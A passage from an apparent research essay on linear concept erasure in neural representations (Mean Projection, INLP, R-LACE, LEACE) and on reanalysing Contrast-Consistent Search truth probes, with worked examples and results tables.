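Accuracy can also stay above chance without outliers. If two classes are the same size, with every member of class A at 0 and class B split evenly between −1 and +1, their means are equal, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 75% of the inputs correctly.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognised that Mean Projection is sensitive to outliers and proposed using a median instead. The *Tukey depth* of a point measures how centrally it lies within a class. It is the smallest number of class members on either side of any flat boundary through the point, counting members on the boundary itself. A *Tukey median* is a point with the greatest depth, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median. Tukey Median Projection ablates the direction from one class's Tukey median to the other's.

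To compare the two methods, we add a second coordinate to the outlier example, +1 for class A and −1 for class B. Class A now has nine points at (1, 1) and one at (−9, 1), and class B has nine at (−1, −1) and one at (9, −1). The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the mean-difference direction is (0, 1). The Tukey medians are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where most of each class lies, so the direction between them is (0.71, 0.71).

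| | Best accuracy with a linear classifier | R² for the label |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 100% | 1 |
| Ablating the mean-difference direction | 90% | 0 |
| Ablating the direction between Tukey medians | 55% | 0.1 |

Which direction is better to ablate depends on whether we measure loss or accuracy. Ablating the mean-difference direction leaves only the first coordinate. A linear probe on that coordinate can't achieve a lower convex loss than a constant prediction, but a linear classifier can still use it to reach 90% accuracy. Ablating the direction between the medians puts nine members of each class at one shared point, so accuracy falls almost to chance. But the two outliers lie on opposite sides of that point, so the class means still differ and a regression can explain a tenth of the label's variance.

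Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove that after their median projection, every linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two medians' depths. The projection sends both medians to the same point. A classifier whose boundary passes through that point misclassifies at least as many members of each class as the depth of that class's median. Any other boundary can be reached by sliding one of these boundaries away from the point, which can correct errors on one class but not on both. In the example, both depths are 9, and the best classifier makes exactly 9 errors out of 20.

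However, a Tukey median can have low depth in high dimensions. In general, the method is guaranteed to force only at least m/(d + 1) errors, rounded up, where m is the size of the smaller class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues construct datasets on which no one-dimensional ablation can force more than m/d errors, rounded up, so their method is close to the best possible in the worst case. With d = 1,024 and 5,000 inputs in each class, both bounds are 5 errors out of 10,000.

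Their construction places one class at the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron to more dimensions. In ten dimensions, let class A be spread equally over the ten corners of a regular simplex that occupies nine of the dimensions, and let class B be at a single point far above its centre. The tenth coordinate, height, separates the classes perfectly. Ablating height moves class B to the centre of the simplex, which makes the class means equal. But on the line from the centre to one corner, scaled so that the corner is at 1, the other nine corners project to −1/9 and class B projects to 0. A threshold just below 0 misclassifies only the tenth of class A at that corner, so its accuracy is 95% when the classes are the same size. Class A is arranged along this line as in the outlier example, with nine tenths of it slightly to one side of zero and a tenth of it nine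 times as far out on the other.

Ablating any other single direction also leaves at least 95% accuracy here, so the data have ablation redundancy if we judge probes by accuracy. This qualifies the claim, accepted by both Roger and Mennen, that ablation redundancy requires a nonlinear feature, because the label here is an exact linear function of height. Mennen's proof still applies and R² falls to zero, but zero R² does not mean chance accuracy when the data are this far from Gaussian. Mennen partly allowed for this by attributing the rarity of ablation redundancy to linear probes performing well on data that are not "too wildly non-Gaussian".

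Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend Mean Projection in practice because Tukey medians take a lot of computation in high dimensions. In their experiments on gendered words, one such projection brought linear classifiers close to chance.

### Estimating the means

Equal class means guarantee guardedness only if they are the true means, which researchers have to estimate from a sample. With n examples per class and a within-class variance of s² in every coordinate, each coordinate of the estimated mean difference has an error variance of 2s²/n. Over d coordinates, the error vector has length about s√(2d/n). If this is small compared with the distance between the true means, ablating the estimated direction leaves those means about s√(2d/n) apart.

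The remaining gap is √(2d/n) times the within-class standard deviation s. If the scatter is Gaussian and the same for both classes, the best linear classifier for new data therefore has an accuracy of about Φ(√(d/2n)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The table gives this accuracy for the activation sizes of Roger's two models.

| Examples per class used to estimate the means | d = 1,024 | d = 4,096 |
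|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 53% | 56% |

These accuracies are for the best possible probe. A probe trained on a few new examples would do worse because it would have to estimate the direction of a small remaining gap.

A researcher who trains the probe on the same examples used to estimate the direction could easily miss the remaining gap. Ablating the estimated direction makes the two sample means exactly equal, so the theorem applies to the sample itself. Logistic regression trained on those examples can't do better than a constant prediction, even with a few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions, where it could normally fit random labels. We therefore can't use its failure to judge how much information remains in new activations. A fair test trains the probe on examples that weren't used to estimate the means.

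If the sampled statements differ systematically from the ones a researcher cares about, the estimated mean difference will point in the wrong direction, and more data of the same kind will not help. Haghighatkhah and colleagues list unrepresentative samples as a limitation of all the projection methods they study, since each finds its direction from labelled examples.

### How much of Roger's result was algebra?

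One reader of *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* suspected that Roger's ablation result was "more a fact about linear algebra" than about language models or CCS. The reader generated and plotted artificial data in which a linear classifier could separate the classes reasonably well using either of two dimensions. After the reader ablated the mean-difference direction, no linear classifier had decent accuracy.

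Roger agreed that nothing in the result was specific to neural networks. If we shift two sets of points of any shape until their means are equal, he wrote, it will be hard to find a good linear classifier. But he denied that the result was trivial or true in general. He cited a paper with counterexamples in which a classifier still beats 50% accuracy after the ablation, because outliers pull the mean away from most of the data. He suggested that something like the median would be needed.

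The reader was right about convex losses. Under any convex loss, ablating the true mean difference for a two-valued label stops every linear probe from improving on a constant prediction, whether or not the data come from a network. Roger was right about accuracy, which is what he measured. Certain outliers can let probes keep classifying correctly after the ablation, so the fall in accuracy to about 50% is a finding about his activations. It indicates that they did not have outliers of that kind.

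## Why does removing a trained probe's direction leave the information behind?

The best probe's direction usually differs from the mean-difference direction, so ablating it leaves a gap between the class means that a new probe can use. The two directions are the same if the activations in each class scatter equally in all directions. They differ when the scatter in one coordinate is correlated with the scatter in another, because a probe can then use the second coordinate to cancel some of the scatter in the first.

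### A coordinate that only measures noise

Suppose two equally large classes are Gaussian with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Coordinate 2 can't distinguish the classes by itself, because it has the same distribution in both.

We can write each activation as (±1 + n₁, n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the noise terms. Because of the correlation, 0.9n₂ is the best linear prediction of n₁, and the error of this prediction has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Subtracting it from coordinate 1 gives

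x₁ − 0.9x₂ = ±1 + (n₁ − 0.9n₂)

The label's contribution of ±1 is unchanged, but the standard deviation of the noise has fallen from 1 to 0.44. For example, an input from the positive class with noise (−1.5, −1.4) has activation (−0.5, −1.4), so coordinate 1 has the wrong sign. But x₁ − 0.9x₂ is −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76, which has the right sign because coordinate 2 works as a separate measurement of the noise in coordinate 1.

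The weights (1, −0.9) are optimal for a linear probe here. We get the same direction by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, as in Marks and Tegmark's corrected probe. The class means are 2 apart along these weights and the standard deviation is 0.44, a ratio of 4.59, so the accuracy is Φ(4.59/2) = 98.9%. The ratio is only 2 along the mean-difference direction, so the accuracy there is Φ(1) = 84.1%.

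Ablation reverses the ranking, because removing (1, 0) removes more information about the class than removing (1, −0.9). If we ablate (1, −0.9), only the values along (0.9, 1) remain. Along this direction, the class means are 0.9 and −0.9 and the variance is 0.81 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.43, so a new probe reaches an accuracy of Φ(0.9/√3.43) = 68.7%. If we ablate (1, 0) instead, only coordinate 2 remains, and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can beat 50%.

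| | Accuracy using only this direction | Accuracy of a new probe after ablating it |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, along (1, −0.9) | 98.9% | 68.7% |
| Mean difference, along (1, 0) | 84.1% | 50% |

The two directions can be much further apart than this. Suppose we shrink coordinate 2 to a tenth of its size. Cancelling the same noise now takes ten times the weight on that coordinate, so the best weights are (1, −9), at an angle of 84 degrees to the mean difference. The probe's accuracy is still 98.9%, but ablating its direction leaves an accuracy of 83.9%, almost as high as with coordinate 1 alone. We therefore can't infer much from a probe's accuracy about how much its ablation will remove.

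### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings, and Haufe and colleagues addressed it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A *backward model* recovers a signal from the measurements, and its weights form a *filter*. A *forward model* describes how the signal shows up in the measurements, and its weights form a *pattern*. In our example, (1, −0.9) is the filter and (1, 0) is the pattern.

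A filter can give a large weight to a sensor that records only noise, and no weight to a sensor that records the signal. This matters when someone wants to know where a signal comes from, as in one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a surgeon who has to decide where to remove brain tissue. If the two coordinates were two places in the brain, the filter would give the second place almost as much weight as the first, although only the first is related to the label.

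To turn a filter w into a pattern a, we multiply it by the covariance matrix of the data:

a = Σw

In Mennen's argument, multiplying the best probe's weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the whole dataset gives the direction to ablate. In the example, w = (1, −0.9) and Σ has variances 2 and 1 and covariance 0.9, so Σw = (2 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (1.19, 0), which has no weight on coordinate 2.

Neuroimaging researchers still use this conversion. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to classifiers trained on the connections between brain regions. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to recordings of the brain's magnetic field, because a decoder's raw weights often fall on sources with no relevant signal, where they only cancel correlated noise.

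*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies patterns to *concept activation vectors*, the directions researchers use to represent a concept in a network. It computes the pattern by regressing each coordinate on the label, which gives Cov(x, y)/Var(y). For a 0/1 label, this equals the difference between the class means.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also treats a linear probe as a filter and the difference of means as a pattern, and prefers the pattern for specifying a concept. It supports this choice with continuum regression, a family of methods in which one parameter moves the direction gradually from the filter to the pattern and beyond. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background can mislead a classifier, results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the pattern. This is consistent with the algebra, but it comes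 from one dataset and a task other than erasure.

### How far apart can the two directions be?

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study the same distinction without any noise. They assume that an activation is a sum of features, each multiplied by its own *representation vector*:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input. A linear probe reads feature i by taking the dot product of x with a *probe vector* bᵢ. The result contains zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) plus zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) for every other feature j. The reading is accurate if bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and the other dot products are close to 0, so bᵢ doesn't have to point along aᵢ. In one of their figures, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not orthogonal, but the probe for "cat" is orthogonal to the representation of "happy", so it reads "cat" perfectly.

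Our example has this structure too. If r is the part of n₁ that n₂ does not predict, each activation equals (±1 + r)(1, 0) + n₂(0.9, 1). The noise n₂ acts as a second feature with the representation vector (0.9, 1), and the best probe, (1, −0.9), is orthogonal to it. No probe can cancel r without also canceling the label, because both lie along the label's representation vector, (1, 0).

Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's probe vector and representation vector can be almost orthogonal. They start from nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and two more, a\* and b\*, and set

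aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*

The product aᵢ·bᵢ is still about 1, because cᵢ is the only part the two vectors share, and the products between different features stay close to 0. But aᵢ and bᵢ now each have a length of about √(1 + λ²), so the cosine of the angle between them is about 1/(1 + λ²). With λ = 3 the cosine is 0.1, so the angle is again about 84 degrees. The representation vectors of different features have a cosine of about 0.9, so unrelated features point in nearly the same direction.

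The construction depends on long vectors. If no vector is longer than γ and the readings are nearly exact, the cosine between a feature's two vectors must be at least about 1/γ². When all lengths are close to 1, the two vectors must nearly coincide. The theorem shows that this arrangement is possible but doesn't establish that trained networks have it. It does resolve a confusion about sparse autoencoders, which learn one set of weights to detect each feature and another to write it back into the activations. Researchers have asked which set contains the feature's true direction, and Garg and colleagues answer that a feature can have both a probe direction and a representation direction.

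However, the mean difference can differ from a feature's representation vector. Suppose the texts about cats in a dataset are also happier than the rest, by half a unit on average. The difference between the class means is then a_cat + 0.5a_happy. Ablating a_cat alone would leave the class means separated along what remains of a_happy, so a probe could use a text's mood to guess whether it is about cats. To stop every linear probe on that dataset, we have to ablate the direction of the mean difference.

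### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues designed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to ablate directions repeatedly, because ablating one classifier's direction usually leaves information behind. The *nullspace* of a classifier's weights w is the set of points where w·x = 0, and ablating the direction of w moves every activation into it. Each round trains a new linear classifier on the activations left by the earlier rounds, then ablates that classifier's direction. The rounds stop when no classifier beats guessing the majority class, or after a fixed number of rounds, and INLP then combines the ablations into a single projection matrix. A classifier for k classes has k weight vectors, so one round can remove up to k directions.

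Each new direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, because the activations no longer vary along those.

In the correlated-noise example, the first round ablates (1, −0.9) and accuracy falls from 98.9% to 68.7%. The second ablates (0.9, 1) and accuracy falls to 50%. But the two rounds together remove the whole two-dimensional space, including coordinate 2, which by itself never contained any information about the label.

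Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased, measured along the direction from "she" to "he", and 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a linear classifier could tell the male-biased words from the female-biased ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%.

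They also compared ten rounds of INLP with an older approach that ablates hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while ablating ten hand-picked directions left it at 80.7%. They inferred that word vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that people would struggle to think of, and that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace.

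### What the number of rounds counts

The way Ravfogel and colleagues made the labels suggests that one ablation should be nearly enough. A word's label depends only on its value along a single direction v, so v is a filter for the label. If word vectors were Gaussian, Mennen's argument would apply, and ablating the direction of Σv would leave no information about the label. Ablating v itself would leave some behind, because the values along many other directions are correlated with the value along v. This also explains an earlier failure. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing hand-picked gender directions in 2016, and Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of the bias remained afterwards.

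INLP takes many rounds because each one removes only part of the gap between the class means. Removing a direction at an angle θ to the mean difference leaves sin θ of the gap, so ten rounds at 60 degrees would leave 24% of it, and ten at 84 degrees would leave 95%. The number of rounds therefore depends on how far the classifier tilts away from the mean difference to cancel noise, and on how small the gap has to be before a newly trained classifier can't find it.

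Copying a coordinate does not make INLP take more rounds. In the dataset of n identical copies, each class is a single point, and the widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two points. The first classifier's direction is therefore the mean difference, so INLP stops after one round, whether there are 2 copies or 2,000. The correlated-noise example takes two rounds, although only one of its coordinates differs between the classes.

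We can also change the number of INLP rounds without changing the information. Multiplying the activations in the example by a suitable invertible matrix makes the scatter within each class equal in all directions. Every linear probe on the old activations has a counterpart on the new ones that makes the same predictions. But the best probe now lies along the difference between the class means, so INLP needs one round instead of two. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many times a representation repeats something, because it depends on the choice of coordinates.

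The published counts also vary for more mundane reasons. In their 2020 experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues set the number of rounds themselves, using 35 for GloVe and 100, 150 or 300 for short biographies, depending on how they turned the text into vectors. For male-biased and female-biased words in GloVe, Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that INLP reduced accuracy to 50.5% after 14 rounds, while *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* reports that accuracy was still above the majority rate after INLP removed 20 dimensions. In *LEACE*, 20 rounds of INLP on 18 part-of-speech tags removed 360 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, and a classifier could still beat the majority rate.

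INLP does give evidence about high-correlation redundancy. If the second classifier is nearly as accurate as the first, the activations have at least two orthogonal directions that each predict the label well. But people misread INLP by treating the number of directions that can predict gender as the number we have to remove.

### A game between a predictor and a projection

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, which has three of the same authors as the INLP paper, corrects that reading. It looks for the projection that does the most harm to the best possible predictor, and describes the search as a game between two players. One player chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor to make the loss small. The other chooses an orthogonal projection P that removes k dimensions, to make the loss large:

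min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

INLP repeatedly finds the best predictor and ablates its direction, without checking whether a different ablation would make the next predictor perform worse.

For linear regression, the game has an exact solution. If X is the matrix of centred activations and y the list of labels, the best direction to remove is the pattern, Xᵀy, which is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label. This is the direction in Mennen's argument, and ablating it leaves linear regression no better than a constant guess. INLP would first remove the filter, which is the direction of the best regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. These directions generally differ, which proves that INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary.

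INLP is optimal for one kind of loss, the one used in *partial least squares*, which looks for directions with the highest covariance with the label instead of those that predict it best. If INLP trained its probes this way, its first ablation would already remove the right direction. Ravfogel and colleagues mentioned partial least squares in 2020 as a close relative of their method, but noted that maximising covariance is less suited to classification. This holds in our example, where the mean-difference direction is a worse classifier but the better direction to remove.

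For classification, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* found no exact solution and introduced an approximate method, R-LACE. The search is difficult because a mixture of two projection matrices is usually not a projection. R-LACE allows such mixtures during the search, alternates small steps for the two players, and ends with a matrix close to a projection. Later work showed that the difficulty was avoidable, because with two classes the difference between the class means gives the answer directly.

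On the GloVe data from 2020, removing one dimension with R-LACE was enough to bring linear classifiers close to 50% accuracy. For the biographies, the next table shows how well new linear classifiers could predict each person's gender and profession from BERT's activations, reduced to 300 dimensions.

| | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 99.0% | 79.1% |
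| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Always guessing the majority | 53.5% | 30.0% |

The second row closely resembles the example with the shrunken coordinate, because removing an excellent probe's direction barely affected how well other probes could predict gender. INLP eventually removed gender as thoroughly as R-LACE did, but it lowered accuracy in predicting professions by seven percentage points. In both datasets, nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender from the word vectors after R-LACE.

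R-LACE also worked on raw pixels, where we can see what it removes. In photographs of faces reduced to 50 by 50 pixels, removing one dimension lowered the accuracy of linear classifiers for glasses, smiles, beards and other attributes to within one percentage point of the majority rate. For "glasses", the projection put something like a pair of sunglasses on every face. For "smile", it blurred the area around the mouth. The removed directions looked like the concepts themselves, as we would expect of patterns.

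### Mean Projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues reached the same conclusion about gender without any search, by ablating the difference between the class means. They attribute INLP's slowness to the support vector machine (SVM), the classifier that the 2020 paper mainly used. An SVM finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. If the classes are separable, only the points in each class closest to the boundary determine it.

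Suppose class A has 98 activations close to (2, 4) and two more at (1, 5) and (1, −5), while class B has 98 close to (−2, −4) and two more at (−1, −5) and (−1, 5). The two stray points in each class are the closest to the other class, so they determine the SVM's direction, which is (1, 0). Ablating it leaves coordinate 2, on which a threshold at 0 still classifies 99% of the points correctly. The difference between the class means depends on all the points, and ablating that direction instead makes the two groups of 98 nearly overlap.

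With male-biased and female-biased words from GloVe, one Mean Projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, about the same as after 14 rounds of INLP. With neutral words as a third class, chance is 33.3% and Mean Projection has to remove two mean differences. Removing both reduced accuracy to 34.1%, compared with 34.9% after 12 rounds of INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP generally needed 10 to 15 rounds to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender.

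INLP still did better than Mean Projection on some other tests, which could have meant that its extra rounds were removing subtler traces of gender. One was SimLex-999, which compares the similarity of word vectors with human ratings of word similarity. The correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP, but only to 0.385 after Mean Projection. Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested that the original vectors contain a large gender component that human similarity judgements do not share.

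Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed that most of the gain came between the 8th and the 14th round, when linear classifiers had already lost most of their ability to predict gender. They replaced the later rounds with ablations of random directions, drawn so that directions with more variance were more likely, and ran each version 500 times:

| | Mean SimLex-999 correlation |
|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.373 |
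| INLP, 35 rounds | 0.489 |
| INLP, 8 rounds, then 27 random directions | 0.486 |
| Mean Projection, then 34 random directions | 0.478 |
| 35 random directions only | 0.447 |

Removing random directions, which have nothing to do with gender, accounts for nearly all of the improvement, so the gain comes from having fewer dimensions. A second test measured how strongly words for careers, mathematics or science are associated with male names. Removing random directions alone did not reduce these associations, and in most cases slightly increased them. After Mean Projection, though, removing random directions had much the same effect as INLP's later rounds. The first targeted ablation mattered, but there is no sign that INLP's extra ones removed more gender information.

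INLP changed the word vectors much more than Mean Projection did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words. INLP replaced 43 of these 120 neighbours, and Mean Projection replaced 8. Anyone who uses INLP to study the effect of removing a concept is therefore also studying the loss of many unrelated dimensions.

### LEACE and oblique projection

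Mean Projection removes the right direction, but an orthogonal projection is not the smallest change that makes the class means equal. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) gives the smallest change that any projection can achieve. Let μ be the mean of all activations and W the *whitening* matrix, which rescales the activations so that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The formula is

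r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The formula whitens an activation and uses P to project it orthogonally onto the directions in which whitened activations covary with the label. It then uses W⁺ to reverse the whitening and subtracts the result from the original activation.

With two classes, this becomes simpler. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the mean difference and w = Σ⁻¹δ the weights of the best least-squares probe. Then

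r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

LEACE uses both directions, reading out the label with the filter w and subtracting the result along the pattern δ. In the correlated-noise example, the orthogonal projection sets coordinate 1 to zero, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). LEACE replaces coordinate 1 with its best estimate from coordinate 2, which gives (0.9x₂, x₂). The average squared change is 1.19 for LEACE and 2 for the orthogonal projection.

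This is an *oblique projection*. It moves every point parallel to δ, as an orthogonal projection does, but onto a line or surface that need not be perpendicular to δ. *LEACE* proves that a projection prevents linear probes from predicting the label exactly when it makes the covariance between activations and label zero. This condition determines which direction the projection must remove, but leaves us free to choose the line or surface it projects onto.

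In an example with four points, coordinate 1 and the label are independent, each +1 or −1, and coordinate 2 is their sum. The difference between the class means is (0, 2), so the information about the label must be removed from coordinate 2.

| Activation | Label | After orthogonal projection | After oblique projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
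| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 2 | 1 |

Both projections make the two classes identical. The orthogonal projection sets coordinate 2 to zero, while the oblique projection sets it equal to coordinate 1. This keeps the part of coordinate 2 that was unrelated to the label and makes the mean squared change half as large as under the orthogonal projection.

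Two projections that remove the same direction preserve the same information, even if one changes the activations less. They differ only in how far they shift each point along that direction, so we can compute either result from the other. For example, we can turn (1, 0) into (1, 1) and back. A newly trained linear probe can therefore do equally well on both. The choice of projection matters for components that we do not retrain, such as the network's later layers, which depend on activations staying close to their original values.

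A practical drawback of oblique projections is that they can make activations longer. In the table, (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). When *LEACE* erased a concept at every layer of language models, activations at certain layers of some models grew without limit. The paper solved this by blending the oblique projection with the orthogonal one, just enough to keep the total variance from rising. The blend still hides the label from linear probes, because both projections remove the covariance between the activations and the label.

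If we know the label of every input we want to edit, we can use a variant called Oracle LEACE, which shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean, without removing a direction. In the correlated-noise example, it subtracts (1, 0) from every activation in one class and adds it to every activation in the other. The average squared change is 1, smaller than for either projection. Both coordinates keep all their noise, so the activations still vary in every dimension they did before, but no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

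## What did the experiments on truth probes show?

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced CCS, the method Roger used for his twenty probes, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They designed it for questions on which human labels might be wrong or unavailable. They wanted to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is false.

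### How CCS finds a probe

CCS turns each yes-no question into a *contrast pair*, two statements that answer it in opposite ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two activations differ because one statement is true and the other false, and because the statements end in different words. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" statements.

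A linear probe then gives the two statements probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the *consistency loss*, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the *confidence loss*, is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Without the confidence loss, a probe could reach a loss of zero by answering 0.5 every time. With both terms, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. If a probe always gives the same answer, the best one is 0.4, with a total loss of 0.2.

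To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and predicts "yes" if the result is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since both come from the same probe, the answer depends only on the sign of w·(x⁺ − x⁻), where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two activations and w is the probe's weight vector. CCS is therefore a linear classifier of the difference between two activations.

This explains an odd result in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. On held-out questions, the probes often rated both statements in a pair as true or both as false, and their loss was sometimes higher than the 0.2 that a constant answer gives. They were still accurate because the true statement only has to score higher than the false one.

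### Twenty probes and one ablation

Roger used two older models, UnifiedQA (2020) and GPT-J (2021). UnifiedQA has 11 billion parameters and was built for question answering, while GPT-J was trained only to predict the next piece of text. He took activations from the last layer of UnifiedQA's encoder and the last layer of GPT-J, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

He kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Burns and colleagues used no such filter in the original CCS paper, and their accuracies were lower. On UnifiedQA, CCS averaged 82.1% over ten datasets and supervised probes averaged 89.8%. On GPT-J, the averages were 61.7% and 78.1%. The filter also makes it easier to find many good probes, because it keeps datasets whose classes are well separated.

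Roger calls his repeated search for orthogonal probes *recursive CCS* and credits the idea to Nora Belrose. When he trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds, and the drop was especially small on UnifiedQA. Ablating the first probe's direction on UnifiedQA lowered the accuracy of the next CCS probe from 92% to 91%.

When he ablated the mean-difference direction instead, accuracy fell to about 50% for CCS and supervised probes alike.

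Although there were many good directions, ordinary CCS kept finding roughly the same one when Roger ran it with different seeds on datasets where it was accurate. He considered a cosine of 0.4 between two runs quite large; two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. A search that keeps returning to one direction therefore doesn't show that it is the only good one.

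CCS can also miss information that a supervised probe can find. When Roger added a distracting phrase such as "That's right!" to the end of GPT-J's input, CCS became much less accurate on the last layer, but supervised logistic regression did not. CCS did better on activations from eight layers earlier.

### How good is a random direction?

Roger used Burns and colleagues' rule of swapping all predictions when accuracy is below 50%. Without it, the untrained random probes that averaged 75% on some easy datasets would average 50% on any dataset, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their accuracies add up to 100%. The swap uses one bit of information from the labels to turn a probe with 25% accuracy into one with 75%. But if the activations contain nothing about truth, the swap raises accuracy only slightly. With 400 test questions, the number Burns and colleagues had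 for most datasets, coin flips would average about 52% after the swap.

The rest of the 75% depends on how much of the activations' variation concerns truth. Suppose the difference vectors x⁺ − x⁻ form two equally large Gaussian classes, one for each correct answer, with scatter spread over many dimensions. Let r² be the variance between the class means divided by the total variance within the classes. After the swap, the average accuracy of a random probe is then

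1/2 + arctan(r)/π

The average accuracy is exactly 75% if half of all the variance lies between the classes (r = 1), 60% if a tenth does, and 53% if a hundredth does. So on Roger's easy datasets, the difference between "yes is correct" and "no is correct" may account for around half of the variation in the difference vectors. This is plausible because the two statements in a pair share their topic and nearly all of their wording, and subtracting one activation from the other cancels what they share.

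Roger concluded that CCS was better than random but "not by a huge margin". The CCS co-author who replied disagreed with the phrasing, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. The co-author also doubted that random probes do so well on most models and datasets, and remembered them scoring close to 50% in an earlier test. Both points are compatible with Roger's advice to report random-probe accuracy alongside that of any trained probe.

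### Do orthogonal probes use different information?

Roger claims that the twenty probes use completely different information because their weights are orthogonal, but probes with orthogonal weights can still have correlated scores. The covariance between two probes' scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weights. For CCS, Σ should be the covariance matrix of the difference vectors, since those determine the answers. Orthogonal weights make the scores' covariance zero only in special cases, such as when the difference vectors vary equally in all directions.

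Two probes with high accuracy must agree on most questions, so the 8% that the first UnifiedQA probe gets wrong are more informative. The second probe will get about nine in ten of these right if its errors are unrelated to the first probe's, but most of them wrong if both probes rely on the same signal with the same noise. We can't tell which is true from the accuracies Roger reports.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025), a later reanalysis of CCS, gives some evidence. Schouten and Bloem classified statements with each of the first five principal components of the difference vectors in Llama-2-7b. Principal components are orthogonal directions whose values are also uncorrelated, so they meet the stricter condition that Roger's probes might not have met.

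| Accuracy on the answer word | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 47% | 51% | 50% | 54% |
| Cities and countries | 99% | 63% | 55% | 41% | 55% |
| SNLI (inference between sentences) | 77% | 59% | 77% | 60% | 56% |

On the first two datasets, one component classifies almost perfectly and the others are not much better than guessing. This fits the view that many orthogonal probes can classify well because they all use one shared signal. On SNLI, by contrast, two uncorrelated directions each reach 77%.

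Multiple useful directions may represent different features. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, Schouten and Bloem found that the direction with the strongest contrast tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The next direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

If many boundaries separate the same two clusters, as the CCS co-author suggested, that also affects how we count candidates for a model's "beliefs". Roger argued that identifying the right direction would take at least 20 bits, because combinations of the twenty good directions are often good too. But choosing among these directions matters only to the extent that they give different answers.

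Activations do not form two clean clusters on every dataset. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) plots activations from T5-base, a much smaller model, on the question-answering dataset BoolQ, and the CCS boundary does not cleanly separate true from false. Roger's 90% filter excluded cases where even a supervised probe has trouble, so the co-author's explanation is more plausible for Roger's data than in general.

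### Would the twenty probes do better together?

The amount of shared noise also determines whether an ensemble of the twenty probes would beat the best one, which Roger doubted and two commenters expected. Suppose k probes have equal accuracy, and within each class their scores have equal variance and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores multiplies the gap between the classes, measured in standard deviations, by

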